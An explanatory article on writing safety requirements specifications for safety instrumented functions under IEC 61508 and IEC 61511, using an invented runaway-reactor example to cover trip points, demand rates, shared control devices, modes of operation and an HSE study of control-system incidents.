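# Specifying a safety instrumented function: safe state, trip point, response time and integrity level

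## The parts of a safety instrumented function and its specification

A safety instrumented function (SIF) is one automatic protective action against one hazard, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel is too high. One device measures a condition in the process, a second compares the measurement with a limit, and a third acts on the process when the measurement passes that limit. The equipment that does this is a safety instrumented system (SIS), and a single system often carries out several functions. Before anyone designs the equipment, engineers record in a safety requirements specification (SRS) what each function must do and how reliably. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this work: IEC 61508 for industry in general, and IEC 61511 for chemical plants, refineries and the rest of the process industry.

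Safety instrumented functions belong to the wider subject of functional safety, which the introductory guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) defines as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a thermal sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to respond to anything. The guide treats functional safety as only one way of dealing with a hazard and gives primary importance to means such as inherently safe design.

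### An example reactor

This section uses a simple invented reactor to define the terms. The reaction inside gives off heat, and a pump circulates coolant to remove it. If the pump fails, the temperature starts to rise after a short delay, and without intervention the vessel ruptures. One SIF guards against this. When a thermometer in the vessel reaches a set reading, a valve opens to inject an agent that stops the reaction. All the numbers are illustrative.

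| Fact about the reactor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Normal operating temperature | 120 °C |
| Failures of the coolant pump | one in ten years |
| Delay between pump failure and the start of the rise | 1 minute |
| Rate of rise after that | 3 °C a minute |
| Temperature at which the vessel ruptures | 180 °C |
| Thermometer reading at which the valve opens | 150 °C |
| Lag of the thermometer behind the true temperature | 1 minute |
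| Time the agent takes to halt the rise | 2 minutes |

The steady rate of 3 °C a minute is a simplification. A real runaway reaction usually speeds up as it gets hotter, so the temperature rises faster just before rupture than at the start.

### Sensor, logic solver and final element

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the first edition of IEC 61511-1, from 2003, without technical changes. A later edition has replaced that text, but the 2003 definitions describe the parts of a safety instrumented function clearly. A sensor is a device, or a combination of devices, that measures the process condition. A logic solver turns the information from the sensors into commands. It may be a programmable controller, a set of electrical relays or a pneumatic circuit. A final element carries out the physical action that brings the process to a safe state. It includes its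 auxiliaries, such as the actuator that moves a valve and the solenoid valve that controls the actuator.

On the reactor, the thermometer is the sensor, the device that compares its reading with 150 °C is the logic solver, and the injection valve is the final element. These three form a chain, so the function fails if any one of them fails. If the valve has rusted shut, for example, the function fails however reliable the logic solver is. The requirements therefore apply to the whole chain. IEC includes everything from the sensor through the control logic and communication links to the final actuator, along with any critical action by a human operator. If a person is part of the chain, the 2003 text requires the specification to state how available and how reliable that person's action must be.

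Parts of the chain can consist of several devices. Engineers write "M out of N" for an arrangement of N independent channels in which any M are enough to perform the function. With three thermometers in a two-out-of-three arrangement, the reactor's valve would still open when needed if one thermometer stuck at a low reading, and would not open if one jumped to a falsely high reading.

Functions can also share equipment. The logic solver that monitors the reactor's temperature might also monitor its pressure and open a vent, making two functions in one SIS. If the two need different levels of reliability, the shared hardware and software must meet the higher one, unless the designers can show that the less demanding function cannot harm the other. The 2003 text also calls for a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final elements without going through the logic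 solver, unless the specification waives this requirement.

### Separation from the ordinary control system

A plant already has instruments that measure temperatures and move valves. They belong to what IEC 61511 calls the basic process control system, which keeps the process running as its operators want. On the reactor, this system might hold the temperature at 120 °C by adjusting the coolant flow. A designer might want to use its thermometer and controller for the protective function as well.

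The control system can itself cause the emergency. Suppose both systems rely on one thermometer, and it sticks at a reading slightly below 120 °C. The controller then reduces the coolant flow. The reactor heats up, but the reading never reaches 150 °C, so the injection valve stays shut. A single fault has both created the demand (the process condition that requires the function to act) and disabled the function.

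Under the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, designers may not use the same device for both process control and the safety function if its failure would upset the control system and so cause a demand on the function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Designers most often consider sharing sensors and valves. If the plant owner does not intend to qualify the control system to the safety standard, the control system must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS, though the two may still exchange operating information. If the SIS also performs tasks unrelated to safety, any hardware or software for those tasks that could harm a safety function must meet the safety requirements too.

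The standard also limits how much protection a plant may attribute to an ordinary control system. If the system does not conform to the standard, analysts must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. They must also assume that the system reduces a risk by a factor of less than ten. An owner who wants to claim more must design the control system to the safety standard.

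Equipment in separate cabinets can still fail for the same reason, as can two thermometers of the same make in the same vessel. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Assessors therefore have to consider whether the systems share parts, whether they use different kinds of equipment, and whether they are physically separate.

### The other layers of protection

The SIF is one of several defences that a plant may have against the same hazardous event. IEC 61511 defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Relief valves and emergency plans are protection layers, and the size of a vessel that holds a dangerous chemical can also be one.

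A diagram in the 2003 edition shows the typical layers as concentric rings around the process. The basic control system, monitoring alarms and operator supervision are closest to the process. The means of prevention come next and lower the frequency of the hazardous event. They include mechanical devices, alarms to which an operator responds with a corrective action, and safety instrumented systems. The means of mitigation lie outside these and reduce the consequences of the event after it happens. They may also include safety instrumented systems. The outermost layers are the plant's emergency response, such as evacuation, and the surrounding community's, such as emergency broadcasts.

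The reactor's function is preventive because it acts before the vessel ruptures. A function that released the pressure in a vessel after detectors had confirmed a gas leak would be mitigation. Both could use the same kinds of sensor, logic solver and valve, but they differ in which event they address and whether that event has already occurred.

How much one layer must achieve depends on what the others achieve, and independence between layers matters most here. Two layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but the second adds no protection against a fault that disables both. The standard gives the example of plugging, where process material that blocks a relief valve may also block the SIS sensor.

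### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

IEC 61508 covers safety functions carried out by electrical, electronic or programmable electronic systems, whatever the application. IEC's examples include emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signalling, crane load indicators, anti-lock brakes and dose controls for radiotherapy machines. The first three of the standard's seven parts set out general, hardware and software requirements, the fourth contains definitions, and the last three contain examples, guidelines and an overview of techniques. Committees also base standards for particular industries on it, using each industry's vocabulary and sometimes simpler requirements.

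IEC 61511 is the version of IEC 61508 for the process industry, which includes chemicals, oil refining, oil and gas production, pulp and paper, and non-nuclear power generation. Manufacturers of safety controllers and valves generally follow IEC 61508, while the engineers who combine these devices into a system for a particular plant, and the owner who runs the plant, follow IEC 61511.

The second edition of IEC 61508, whose Part 1 was published on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still in force in late 2026. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported that a first draft of the third edition had gone out for comment. National committees voted on a later draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), between February and May 2025. IEC's catalogue entry for the final text still lists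 the edition as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The scope of the final text includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. The catalogue already calls the document IEC 61508-1:2026, but *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, an industry body that nominates members to the British committee, puts publication in early 2027. The Association's date seems more likely, since voting is open until mid-November.

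In February 2026, IEC (2026) began selling a bundle of existing documents as IEC 61511:2026, where the year is the date of the bundle. It contains Part 1 from 2016 with its 2017 amendment, Parts 2 and 3 from 2016, and two technical reports from 2018 and 2020.

### When engineers write the specification, and what it contains

The specification has a fixed place in the safety life cycle, the sequence of work set out in IEC 61511. First, a team studies the process design and the plant's layout and staffing, identifies what could go wrong and through what sequence of events, and estimates how much each risk must be reduced. The team then divides that reduction among the protection layers. A SIF covers only the part left for instruments. The specification comes next, followed by the equipment design. After installation, engineers test the system against the specification, a step called validation.

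IEC requires the requirements to be complete before design begins. However, the 2003 text of IEC 61511 notes that a team may be unable to recognise common cause failures during the first hazard analysis, because the protective equipment has not yet been designed. The team must then return to the requirements once the design is complete.

An error in the specification is especially hard to catch later. If the hazard analysis had put the reactor's rupture temperature at 180 °C when it was actually 155 °C, a perfectly built system would open its valve at 150 °C, pass every test against its specification and still fail to prevent the rupture. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which is one caused by an error in specification, design, software or procedure rather than by random hardware wear. Repairing or replacing parts does not remove it.

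IEC 61511 lists more than two dozen items for the specification. The main fields are these:

- Hazard: the harmful event that the function exists to prevent or mitigate.
- Demand: the condition in the process that requires the function to act, and how often to expect it.
- Safe state: the stable condition of the process that avoids the hazardous event or sufficiently mitigates it.
- Trip point: the measured value at which the function must act.
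- Response time: the time the equipment may take from the trip condition at the sensor to the completed action of the final element.
- Target failure probability: the highest acceptable chance that the function fails when a demand comes, which places it in one of four bands called safety integrity levels (SIL).
- Maximum spurious trip rate: how often the function may act when there is no demand.

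One sentence can specify several of these. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the cover lifts by 5 mm or more, the system must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within 1 second, at SIL 2. The trip point is 5 mm, the safe state is a stationary blade and the response time is 1 second. The sentence omits how often operators lift the cover, which IEC uses to choose the SIL, and any limit on how often the brake may engage for no reason.

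A first draft of the reactor's specification might read: "When the thermometer reads 150 °C, the system must open the injection valve and stop the reaction before the vessel reaches 180 °C." That covers the hazard, the trip point and, loosely, the safe state. Engineers can calculate an acceptable response time from the rates and delays in the table, but they need other information to set the target failure probability and the limit on spurious trips. The first depends on how many people a rupture could hurt and how much protection the other layers provide. The second depends largely on the cost of losing a batch unnecessarily.

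## Functional requirements and integrity requirements

With only the draft sentence for the reactor, engineers would know roughly what to build but not how reliable to make it. The standards treat these as two classes of requirement. A functional requirement specifies what to measure, at what value to act, what to move, how quickly, and in what state to leave the process. An integrity requirement sets how likely the function must be to do this when a demand occurs. The IEC 61511 definition of an SRS, as quoted by Jahanian (2025), includes the functional requirements and safety integrity level of each SIF.

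A functional requirement can begin as a statement that the hazard must not occur. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, uses the example of a busy road, where the hazard is that pedestrians and moving traffic try to occupy the same area at the same time. The functional requirement is to keep the two apart in time or space, which a controlled crossing, a footbridge or an underpass could do. The integrity requirement at this stage is the amount by which the chosen measure must reduce the risk. For the reactor, the initial functional requirement would be that the vessel stays below 180 °C after the coolant pump fails. The thermometer, the 150 °C setting and the injection valve are specified later, as one way of meeting that requirement.

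### Getting one right and the other wrong

Suppose an engineer specifies a trip point of 185 °C instead of the correct 150 °C, and the manufacturer supplies equipment that would fail to open the valve only once in a thousand demands. The vessel ruptures at 180 °C, before the thermometer can read 185 °C, so the valve stays shut every time the pump fails and the equipment prevents no ruptures. If the trip point were correct but the valve stuck half the time, the equipment would still prevent half of the ruptures.

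| Version of the function | Trip point | Equipment fails to act | Expected ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No function | none | not applicable | one in 10 years |
| Reliable equipment, wrong action | 185 °C | 1 time in 1,000 | one in 10 years |
| Unreliable equipment, right action | 150 °C | 1 time in 2 | one in 20 years |
| Reliable equipment, right action | 150 °C | 1 time in 1,000 | one in 10,000 years |

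A better valve or more frequent testing would make an unreliable safety function more reliable, but would not correct a wrong trip point. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that redundancy and highly reliable components do not help if nobody has specified the required function.

Fowler makes this into a general formula:

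actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − reduction lost when the function fails to act − new risk from incorrect or spurious action

The maximum risk reduction is what the function would achieve if it never failed. It depends only on what the function does and how well it does it. Fowler expects some risk to remain even then, because the function will not be able to deal with some hazardous situations. Suppose that one in twenty of the reactor's pump failures coincides with a contaminated batch that reacts too fast for the agent to stop. Without protection, the vessel ruptures 0.1 times a year. A perfect function would prevent 0.095 ruptures a year and leave 0.005, or one in 200 years. If the owner can tolerate only one rupture in 1,000 years, no improvement in reliability will be enough, and the engineers need a faster agent or a different kind of protection.

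Engineers therefore have to work out what a failure-free function would achieve before they decide how often it may fail. Drawing on his own earlier research, Fowler argues that some safety practice in rail and aviation concentrates on the reliability of the safety equipment and pays too little attention to how much risk that equipment could remove.

### Sorting the contents of the specification

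Clause 10.3 of IEC 61511 lists what a specification must include. The 2003 list, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, has 27 items. Ed Marszal, a safety consultant on the ISA 84 committee, which helps develop the standard, counts 29 in the 2016 edition. One addition concerns how technicians carry out proof tests, the periodic tests that reveal hidden faults.

The standard does not divide the list into classes, so any sorting involves judgement. Jahanian uses seven classes of requirement, but the 2003 items can be sorted into three, roughly as follows.

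| Functional | Integrity | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each function | Safety integrity level and mode of operation | Overrides, inhibits and bypasses |
| Safe state for each function | Sources of demand and demand rate | Interfaces with other systems and with operators |
| Safe states that create a hazard when they occur together | Common cause failures | Extremes of the environment |
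| Measurements and trip points | Proof test intervals | Procedures for starting up and restarting |
| Output actions and what counts as success | Feasible repair time | Normal and abnormal modes of the plant and its procedures |
| Logic that connects inputs to outputs | Maximum spurious trip rate | Requirements for the application software |
| Response time | | Survival of a major accident |
| Manual shutdown | | |
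| Whether the function acts on gaining or losing power | | |
| Reset after a shutdown | | |
| Response to the system's own failure modes | | |
| Action on detecting a fault | | |
| Dangerous combinations of outputs | | |
| Functions required in each operating mode | | |

Some of these items could be classified differently. The sources of demand are a functional matter because they help designers decide what conditions the function must handle, while the rate of demand helps set the integrity target. The spurious trip rate is a frequency, so it fits best with the integrity items, even though a function that trips too often still protects against its hazard.

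Lundteigen and Rausand count correct behaviour under fault conditions as a functional requirement, though the items about faults may look like matters of reliability. Marszal gives the example of an oil refinery's sulphur recovery unit, which burns hydrogen sulphide. Operators sometimes add pure oxygen to the air to increase the unit's capacity, but too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a SIF shuts the unit down at high temperature. If the SIF's temperature sensor breaks, an immediate shutdown could force the whole refinery to cut back, but carrying on unprotected is dangerous. Marszal suggests closing off the pure oxygen and continuing on air until someone repairs the sensor. This is a decision about what the system should do, which engineers cannot derive from a failure probability.

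A mistake in the third column can defeat a function whose specified action and reliability are both correct. For example, a technician might bypass the reactor's thermometer to calibrate it and forget to reconnect it. Several of the column's items also set the conditions on which the reliability figures depend. The 2003 text defines safety integrity as the average probability that the system satisfactorily performs its required functions "under all the stated conditions", and a temperature range is one such condition. According to Marszal, older electrochemical detectors for hydrogen sulphide can dry out and stop working in a hot desert, so a failure rate from a milder climate would be of little use there.

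### Random and systematic failure

The reactor's valve may stick because its parts have corroded, which engineers call a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but the 2003 text explains that equipment made of many components fails at a predictable rate. Engineers can therefore use records from many similar valves to estimate how often to expect a failure.

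The trip point of 185 °C is a systematic failure that defeats the function at every demand from the first day. Other systematic faults cause trouble only in rare circumstances. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes a chemical plant where a reactor's gas valve opened without a command from the program or an operator, and noxious gas escaped through a ruptured vent line. Investigators found that a control card lacked one ground connection, so it responded to commands meant for a different card. Data on how quickly such cards wear out would not have predicted this fault, which had been present since operation began six years earlier and came to light only under a particular combination of plant states.

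Engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand from the failure rates of the parts and details such as how often technicians test them. The trip point is not an input, so the result is the same for 150 °C and 185 °C. In this calculation, the function succeeds if the valve opens at the specified reading, even if that reading is too high to save the vessel.

The usual remedies for random failure do not help either. If the specification calls for three thermometers instead of one, all three will still be set to trip at 185 °C. The system will also pass its tests, as it would if the hazard analysis gave the wrong rupture temperature. An omission is just as hard to catch because, as Jahanian notes, nobody verifies a requirement that is missing from the SRS.

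The standards address systematic failure. Under the 2003 text, engineers should consider all causes of failure when they determine safety integrity, although they can quantify only some of them. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, this is why the standards use integrity levels as well as target probabilities. The probability mainly covers hardware. To qualify for an integrity level, a function must also satisfy all of the level's rules about software and about mistakes in specification, design and operation. To avoid mistakes in the specification, for example, a team might use checklists, semi-formal methods and computer-aided tools.

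Such rules should make an error like 185 °C less likely, but they do not quantify the remaining likelihood. The 2003 text gives two reasons for this. According to one note, systematic failures are unpredictable by nature. According to another, the difficulty lies in the current state of knowledge, so better methods may be possible. In either case, a function with a calculated failure probability of one in a thousand may fail more often, because the calculation leaves out errors in the specification.

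### The Health and Safety Executive's study of 34 incidents

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looked at past incidents to find out where control systems go wrong. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis of the 1995 first edition unchanged. The analysts took 34 incidents and assigned the primary cause of each to one phase in the life of the control system. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, published the breakdown:

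- specification: 44.1%, or 15 incidents
- changes after commissioning: 20.6%, or 7 incidents
- design and implementation: 14.7%, or 5 incidents
- operation and maintenance: 14.7%, or 5 incidents
- installation and commissioning: 5.9%, or 2 incidents

According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, these results draw on the incidents the booklet describes in detail and another 22 it summarises with their primary and secondary causes.

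Brazendale reports that in some of the specification cases the owners had not analysed the plant's hazards thoroughly enough, and that in others nobody had considered what a critical failure of the control system would mean for the specification. HSE's specification category covers both functional and integrity requirements, as shown in the part of the classification reproduced in IPESearch's trade article *Endress Hauser safety system design*. (The article wrongly describes the 44% as cases of incorrect equipment.) Brazendale's breakdown does not separate the two classes of requirement, so the share of incidents caused by a wrongly specified action, such as the trip at 185 °C, must be 44% or less.

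Brazendale warns that the sample is too small for statistical significance. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample of all control system failures, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share between about 30% and 60%. The sample was probably not random, because HSE uses its case studies to show how people could have prevented obvious defects. Brazendale also suggests that "most" failures may have their root cause in the specification, but 15 out of 34 is less than half, though it is the largest group. He cites other studies in support, especially of software, in which specification errors account for most faults.

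The method is also limited because its categories are all phases of human work, with none for random hardware failure. A valve that corroded because nobody tested it would presumably count under operation and maintenance. The study therefore cannot show how common systematic failures are relative to random ones. It does show that bad specifications have led to serious incidents, and that among these incidents specification was the primary cause three times as often as design. HSE maintained in 2003 that the findings still applied despite advances in technology, but the incidents are now more than thirty years old.

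### The dispute over where the fields belong

IEC 61511 asks for many of its items function by function. The safe state, the demand rate and the integrity level, for example, all belong to a particular SIF. One way to comply is to fill in a form for each function, with a box for every item on the list. Marszal strongly opposes this practice. In another Kenexis podcast, he defines a specification as a description of physical equipment for the company that will supply it, and argues that much of the list does not fit that definition. He would keep the information in different places:

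| Information | Where Marszal would keep it |
|---|---|
| Description and safe state of each function | List of functions |
| Sources and rate of demand | Hazard analysis report |
| Proof test interval | Reliability calculation or data sheet, usually for each component |
| Method of proof testing | Test procedures, with one general requirement on thoroughness |
| Repair time | Reliability calculation, or a single figure for the plant |
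| Environmental conditions | One document for the whole plant or company |

The specification would then refer the reader to each of these. Marszal's main reason is that if the repair time appears on forty forms and in a calculation, someone will eventually change one and forget the others. Some fields also do not apply to a whole function. The reactor's thermometer might need a test every year and its valve every six months, so the function has no single test interval. Almost every plant he knows uses a repair time of 72 hours for everything, so there is no point in entering it forty times.

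Marszal has a commercial interest in this argument because his company, Kenexis, sells Vertigo, a database program that stores each value once and prints it wherever an engineer needs it. He recommends it repeatedly, but conflicting copies are a problem whatever software a plant uses. He also wants the safe state defined separately for each function, because the charts that engineers use to lay out a shutdown may show dozens of actions for one sensor, and only a few of them prevent the hazard in question.

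The case for keeping the fields together assumes a broader readership for the specification. Under the 2003 text, requirements should help anyone likely to use them at any phase of the life cycle. That includes the supplier, the operator who takes over the plant ten years later, and the engineer who wants to change a trip point. For these readers, the connections between the fields matter as much as the values. An engineer who sees "ruptures at 180 °C" and "trips at 185 °C" on the same page will notice the mistake. If one figure is in a hazard report and the other is on an instrument data sheet, two people may each check their own document and find nothing wrong. Jahanian makes the related argument that a document preserves context that a database loses.

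Some evidence from practice supports this, though it comes from companies and the trade press rather than from systematic studies. An Emerson blog reports that the company's safety consultants often find that an SRS does not clearly describe the hazard scenarios or how the function reaches the safe state. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Defining requirements and optimising safety for oil and gas operations part two* adds that a detailed specification reduces ambiguity and lets later teams trace each requirement to its origin.

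The two sides disagree less about storage than the argument suggests. A plant can store each value once and still display all of a function's values on one page, as in the data sheets Marszal himself describes. The demand rate is harder to settle, because he would replace it in the specification with a reference to the hazard report. Suppliers don't need the rate, as he argues, but the people who run the plant do. The reactor's integrity target assumes that a pump fails once in ten years. If the pump starts to fail every year, the operators will be the first to know, but they can recognise the problem only if the assumption is recorded where they will see it.

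Function-by-function pages also don't show hazards that functions create together. Each function can bring its own part of the plant to a safe state, but if, for example, several vessels release gas into one flare pipe at the same time, the pressure in the pipe can rise too high. Marszal has seen few such cases, but he warns that hazard teams tend to miss them because they study one scenario at a time. He recommends adding a separate checklist question about them to the hazard analysis.

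## The hazard and the demand

The draft specification gives the reactor's hazard as a rupture at 180 °C. That is fine in everyday speech, but engineers use separate terms for the danger, the event that does the damage and the steps that lead to it. The 2003 text of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health. A hazard may act within seconds, as an explosion does, or over years, as a toxic release can. The text does not define the other three terms, so their meaning comes from engineering practice.

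| Term | Meaning | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Potential source of harm | A reaction that can run away |
| Initiating event | Failure that starts the sequence | The coolant pump stops |
| Demand | Process condition that requires the function to act | The temperature is too high |
| Hazardous event | Event in which the hazard causes harm | The vessel ruptures |

The hazard exists whenever the vessel contains reacting material, even if nothing goes wrong. The other three happen at particular moments. Engineers usually enter the hazardous event in the "hazard" field of a specification.

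A pump failure on this reactor normally leads to a demand, but if an operator starts a spare pump within a few minutes, the thermometer never reads 150 °C and there is no demand on the function. A blocked coolant line can also cause a demand while the pump is running normally.

### One function for one event

The 2003 text defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to achieve or maintain a safe state "with respect to a specific hazardous event". In an example from the accompanying guidance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards also reprints, the safety function is to keep the pressure in a particular vessel below 100 bar. A relief valve could perform this function, as could a SIF that closes a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure reaches 100 bar.

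Engineers can judge whether a function worked only if its specification names the event it should prevent. The reactor's injection valve succeeds if the vessel stays intact, whatever happens to the batch. Reliability figures also apply only to the event they were calculated for. The guidance warns against adding a level sensor to a pressure sensor and claiming the combined reliability of both against overpressure. Both sensors protect the same vessel, but the pressure may pass its limit before the level sensor detects a high level.

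The usual formal method for finding these events is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators divides the plant drawings into sections. For each section, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. It asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what would prevent it. For "no flow" in the reactor's coolant line, the team would identify the pump as a cause and the rupture as a consequence. If the existing defences do not reduce the risk enough, the team recommends another, which may be a SIF.

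Under the guidance, a preliminary hazard assessment can begin once engineers have a diagram of the main process flows. The HAZOP generally comes after they have finalised the detailed piping and instrument drawings. The team has to consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. For simple, familiar designs such as offshore wellhead towers, an industry checklist may be enough.

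### Where demands come from

The guidance lists several sources of demands: maintenance errors, operators running a controller by hand, and the loss of services such as cooling water, compressed air, steam or power. In many plants, another important source is a fault in the ordinary control system's sensor, valve or controller. An AI agent in charge of the same valves could cause demands in the same way.

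The demand rate is the sum of the rates from all these sources. The reactor's pump fails 0.1 times a year. At the standard's minimum rate for an ordinary control system, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a controller whose failure could overheat the vessel adds another 0.088 a year. The total is then about 0.19 a year, or one demand in just over five years instead of one in ten. (The calculations below keep to the pump alone unless they mention another source.)

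Other layers of protection can lower the demand rate. Suppose an alarm sounds when a thermometer reads 135 °C. If the temperature is rising 3 °C a minute, the operator has five minutes to restore the cooling before the reading reaches 150 °C. If operators succeed four times out of five, a demand on the function occurs once in 50 years. The guidance allows this credit only if the alarm has its own sensor, separate from the SIF's and from any control sensor whose failure could cause the demand. The operator also needs training and enough time to respond. Unless the whole alarm arrangement meets the safety standard, analysts may not claim more than a tenfold reduction.

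### Devices shared between control and safety

One fault in a shared device can both cause a demand and disable the function, as in the example of the stuck thermometer. Clause 11.2.10 permits such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The guidance for this analysis is to add the shared device's dangerous failure rate to the rate of hazardous events from all other causes.

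Suppose the thermometer sticks low once in 20 years, the rest of the function fails once in 1,000 demands, and the control system has no other faults. With one shared thermometer, the expected number of ruptures a year is 0.05 from the thermometer plus 0.0001 from pump failures, or about one rupture in 20 years. With separate thermometers, a stuck control thermometer only adds to the demands on the function, which then total 0.15 a year. The function fails on one in 1,000 of them, which gives one rupture in about 6,700 years. A better injection valve would hardly improve the shared arrangement, because almost all of its risk comes from the thermometer.

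An independent relief valve that fails once in 100 demands would reduce the ruptures caused by the shared thermometer to one in 2,000 years. Under the guidance, the owner compares this kind of figure with the company's own risk limit. The owner takes no credit for the safety function in that comparison because the stuck thermometer has disabled it.

According to the guidance, sharing a single sensor or valve in this way would be acceptable only if automatic checks caught enough of the dangerous failures and the system could still reach a safe state in time, which is difficult even at SIL 1, the lowest integrity level. Sharing is less of a problem when a failure causes no demand, and some sharing helps. If the SIF has three thermometers of its own, the controller can receive all three readings through isolators and use the middle one. A single stuck thermometer then no longer makes the controller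 act on a wrong temperature, so the demand rate falls.

### Low demand, high demand and continuous mode

The 2003 text distinguishes two modes of operation, demand and continuous. The 2016 edition has three, which Ed Marszal reads out in a Kenexis podcast:

- Low demand: the function acts only on demand, no more than once a year.
- High demand: the function acts only on demand, more than once a year.
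- Continuous: the function keeps the process in a safe state as part of normal operation.

The reactor's injection valve is in low demand mode, as are more than 99.9% of functions in the process industry by Marszal's estimate. IEC's example of a brake that stops a rotating blade when someone lifts the cover would be in high demand mode if operators lifted the cover several times a day. Marszal's example of continuous mode is the controller that positions an aircraft's rudder. The 2003 guidance gives an example closer to the process industry, the speed control of a turbine whose protection systems cannot protect against every way that control might fail.

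Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains that a system in demand mode has no influence on the equipment until a demand comes. A seized injection valve therefore does no harm by itself. According to a correction to the standard (IEC, 2016), such a failure can lead to a hazardous event in two ways. Either the failure stays hidden and a demand comes before the next proof test, or automatic checks find it but a demand comes before anyone has made the process safe. In low demand mode, then, "failure" means that the function is not working when a demand comes, and engineers measure it as a probability.

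That measure stops working when demands are frequent. Suppose the injection valve seizes once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year and repair it if necessary. A seized valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time. Multiplying this 1% by the demand rate should give the frequency of ruptures. The last column shows the result if demands arrive at random.

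| Demands | Ruptures by simple multiplication | Expected ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| one in 10 years | one in 1,000 years | one in about 1,000 years |
| one a year | one in 100 years | one in about 140 years |
| ten a year | one in 10 years | one in about 56 years |

At ten demands a year, multiplying the demand rate by the probability that the function is out of order gives a rupture every ten years. That is impossible for a valve that seizes only once in 50 years because, according to the 2003 text, the hazardous event cannot happen more often than the function fails dangerously. When demands are frequent, a demand follows nearly every dangerous failure before the next test, so engineers measure how often the function fails instead of the probability that it is out of order.

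In continuous mode, the function's failure starts the accident, with no separate demand. Marszal calls the difference between high demand and continuous mode "a distinction without a difference", because both need calculations based on frequency. In practice, he allows that rapid automatic checks may find a fault between demands in high demand mode, whereas he regards duplicate equipment as almost the only defence in continuous mode. The 2003 text, however, also allows for a continuous mode system that detects the fault and acts before the hazardous event has time to occur.

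Marszal also argues that the dividing line of one demand a year is technically wrong, because the mode should depend on whether a test or a demand is likely to reveal a failure first. His example is a plant that runs ten batches a day and tests the function before each one. Even with a demand every month, technicians would test the function about 300 times between demands. The definition would put it in high demand mode, but a probability of failure on demand would describe it well. Conversely, a function with a demand every two years and a test every ten years would count as low demand, although demands would reveal most of its failures.

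He is right about the mathematics, and the limit of one demand a year works only if tests are roughly annual. Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, partly addresses this with an older-style definition adapted from IEC 61508. For low demand mode, it also requires that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. At exactly two demands per test, simple multiplication gives a rupture rate equal to the valve's failure rate, which is the highest rupture rate possible. This condition would reclassify the function tested every ten years, but not the batch plant's, because the limit of one demand a year still applies.

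### A hazard that nobody listed

Each function guards against a named event, so an event missing from the list has no function to guard against it. Suppose the agent that stops the reaction gives off a toxic gas when it contacts a certain impurity, and nobody in the HAZOP knew this. After a pump failure, the valve would open at 150 °C, the vessel would survive and the gas would escape. The function would have met its specification, and its failure probability would be correct, but that probability would not account for the gas.

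An unlisted cause of a listed event is less serious. If an operator loads too much of an ingredient and the vessel overheats, the function still responds, because it measures temperature and not the state of the pump. But if the extra material made the temperature rise by 12 °C a minute instead of 3 °C, the vessel would already be at 162 °C when the thermometer read 150 °C. It would rupture a minute and a half later, and the agent takes two minutes to work.

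According to the 2003 guidance, a final hazard analysis is more likely to find new causes of known hazards than new hazards. That is reassuring for functions that respond to the condition of the process, but it is the committee's judgement, given without data. Under the guidance, the team should also check whether failures of the safety systems could create new hazards, but in the gas example the safety system works as intended. The standard suggests further assessments after modifications and at intervals during operation, but none can prove that the list is complete.

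### A demand rate that changes after installation

Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, a trade article, describes a process heater whose fuel gas passed through a filter. The plant set the function's target at SIL 1, assuming staff would service the filter every three months. Budget cuts reduced servicing to once a year, and poor-quality gas clogged the filter more often. Operators recorded five heater trips in five years. The safety system's design had not changed since installation, and technicians regularly tested its devices, so inspecting the equipment alone would have found nothing wrong.

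If the reactor's pump began to fail once a year instead of once in ten years, the same valve with the same tests would allow a rupture about once in 140 years instead of once in 1,000. The 2003 text therefore requires procedures for comparing the actual demand rate with the assumed one, and the guidance says that a higher rate may call for a different integrity level. A large change shows up quickly. If the pump really fails once in ten years, the chance of two or more failures in the first two years is below 2%, so two early failures would justify a review. A change from one failure in ten years to one in five could take decades to show in the plant's records.

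Marszal would keep demand rates in the hazard report and only refer to them in the specification, though in another Kenexis episode he calls them critical to the hazard assessment.

A reliability target for a safety function is meaningful only if the demand rate is known. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the required failure probability from the demand rate and the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event. If a reactor's owner tolerates one rupture in 10,000 years, a function that fails once in 1,000 demands is reliable enough for one demand every ten years. With one demand a year, it would allow ruptures ten times as often as the owner tolerates.

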